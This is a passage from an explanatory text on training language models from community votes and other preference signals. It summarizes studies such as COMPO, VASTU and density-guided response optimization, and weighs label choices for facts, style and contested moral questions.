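Blandness could do more harm in moral advice than in a factual note. Suppose the man had promised his brother rent money and then spent it on a vacation. "You broke a promise and should make it right" might offend the camp that thinks adults should pay their own rent. "Family and money can be a difficult mix" would be inoffensive but useless. Raters could reduce this problem by judging both whether a reply is fair and whether it answers the question, but they would still miss any prejudice that both camps share.

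### Training on one community at a time

A downloaded Reddit comment shows which community voted on it, but not who cast each vote. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) use this in *COMPO* to keep communities' preferences separate. They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, using the same timestamp rule as the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). During training, they put the subreddit's name before each question so that the model could answer the same question differently for r/Conservative and r/askliberal.

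With GPT-4 as the judge, answers from the model given the subreddit's name beat those from an otherwise similar model 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. When the researchers supplied a random subreddit's name, the answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers produced using the correct name. Human annotators preferred the model given the subreddit's name in 46.5% of cases and the other model in 37.1%; the rest were ties.

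All these judges had to guess which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit, not which was better. Only 58% of the human annotators visited the community even occasionally. Adding the subreddit's name raised the reward models' accuracy only slightly, by 0.8 points for politics, 1.2 for gender and sexuality, and 0.1 for science.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize what a community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% of scores in their community and half from the bottom 70%. The best model trained separately for each community scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. The same kind of model trained on all the communities together scored 0.73, so training separately added little.

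Training on votes mattered much more. Models given only instructions scored 0.62 at best, and with simple prompts they missed over 80% of the high-scoring comments. GPT-4o often rejected short, funny or profane comments that the community had liked, and overrated some that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Newer models may do better.

A simple rule that preferred less toxic comments scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so high-scoring comments were slightly more toxic on average than the others, as in the audit of Reddit Answers. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that visibility, timing and herding affect their labels.

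Keeping communities separate prevents a large, angry subreddit from setting the tone for a small, careful one. A developer could also choose to imitate a community with high standards. But if a community rewards moral grandstanding, a model that predicts its votes more accurately will produce more of it. Kumar and colleagues warn about echo chambers and note that their method treats each community as if all its members agreed.

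### Learning from what communities leave standing

Some communities have too few votes for preference pairs, or discuss subjects so sensitive that asking outsiders to label replies could do harm. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, look instead at which kinds of replies are common among those that a community accepts. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn every post and accepted reply into an embedding.
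2. For a new post, find the 150 most similar earlier posts.
3. Give each candidate reply a density, which is its average similarity to the accepted replies on those posts.
4. Label the candidate with the higher density as preferred, and train the language model on the resulting pairs.

The densities were calculated without vote labels and then tested on SHP. Voters preferred the higher-density reply in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model trained on the vote labels, picked the preferred reply in 65% to 80% of pairs. On r/changemyview, the figures were 61% for density and 68% for SteamSHP-XL.

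Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating disorder communities and for Russian-language groups discussing armed conflict. Language models judged the answers on relevance and on how authentic they sounded, and chose the new method's answers over those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same community's text in 54% to 58% of comparisons. The gain is modest, and an answer that sounds authentic in an eating disorder community can still be dangerous.

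In the SHP test, a comment with 900 points counted no more toward density than one with 3, so lucky early votes had less influence. But the method favors typical replies. Suppose 120 of the 150 accepted replies are denunciations and the other 30 are careful. If similarity is 0.9 between replies of the same kind and 0.1 between different kinds, a new denunciation gets a density of (120 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1) / 150 = 0.74, while a new careful reply gets 0.26. The method would label the denunciation as preferred even if the careful replies had earned more votes.

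Gerard and Volkova say that the method reproduces a community's harmful norms along with its good ones, and that groups could manipulate it by flooding a community with replies. They recommend using it only for analysis unless the community consents and has ways to object.

### Choosing a signal

Different parts of the question about the brother's rent need different labels. Whether the landlord can evict him next week is a matter of fact, how gently to say so is a matter of style, and whether the man should pay is a contested moral question.

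| Type of question | Label to start with | What votes can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | A test, calculation or reliable source | Find promising answers to check | Building the checks |
| Style | Blind choices by the intended readers | Provide a large first round of training | Copying a community's bad habits |
| Contested moral matters | Separate ratings from people who tend to disagree | Find varied replies to rate | Recruiting and paying the raters |

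**Checkable facts.** When an answer can be checked for correctness, developers should use the result as the label, not whether the asker accepted the answer. In tests by Spangher and colleagues, programs that looked for correct formulas and proofs scored no more than 0.55 at predicting which mathematics answer the asker would accept, while written criteria about clear, complete reasoning scored about 0.65. The programs may have been poor judges of correctness, but askers may also accept an explanation because they can follow it. If no check exists, votes from a forum where readers can test the answers, such as Stack Exchange, are a better fallback than Reddit scores.

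**Style.** A developer can start by measuring the articulated share on a sample. If it is around 90%, as it is for Stack Overflow votes, written criteria may be enough, and they are easier to inspect and correct. If it is closer to 57%, as it is for stories, the model needs examples of what readers chose. Votes can supply most of these examples when the developer wants that community's style. A few hundred blind comparisons by the intended readers can show whether the votes are misleading.

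**Contested moral matters.** As in a label audit, raters should judge the replies blind and record their own verdicts separately. If 200 people each rate 200 replies, each reply in a set of 2,000 gets 20 ratings. At two minutes per rating and $20 an hour, this costs about $27,000. The developer can then calculate an intercept for each reply and compare it with the reply's Reddit score. Replies where the two differ widely would be good cases for a panel to discuss.

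A prompt may have no single best reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, a study focused on Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people which answers to 107 prompts were acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. Training on an ordinary preference pair would still teach a model to prefer one of them. Only three people judged each prompt, so two made a majority, and the true figure could be quite different. Even so, a developer can easily let raters mark both replies as acceptable and leave those pairs out of preference training.

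Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of like-minded raters. This approach is common among the methods for combining people's preferences surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). It preserves disagreements that an average would hide, but someone still has to decide which group's reward to use for each question. If the groups reject each other's favorite replies and no reply has a high intercept, the developer could write a new reply that states the facts both sides accept and explains where they disagree, then ask the same people to rate it.
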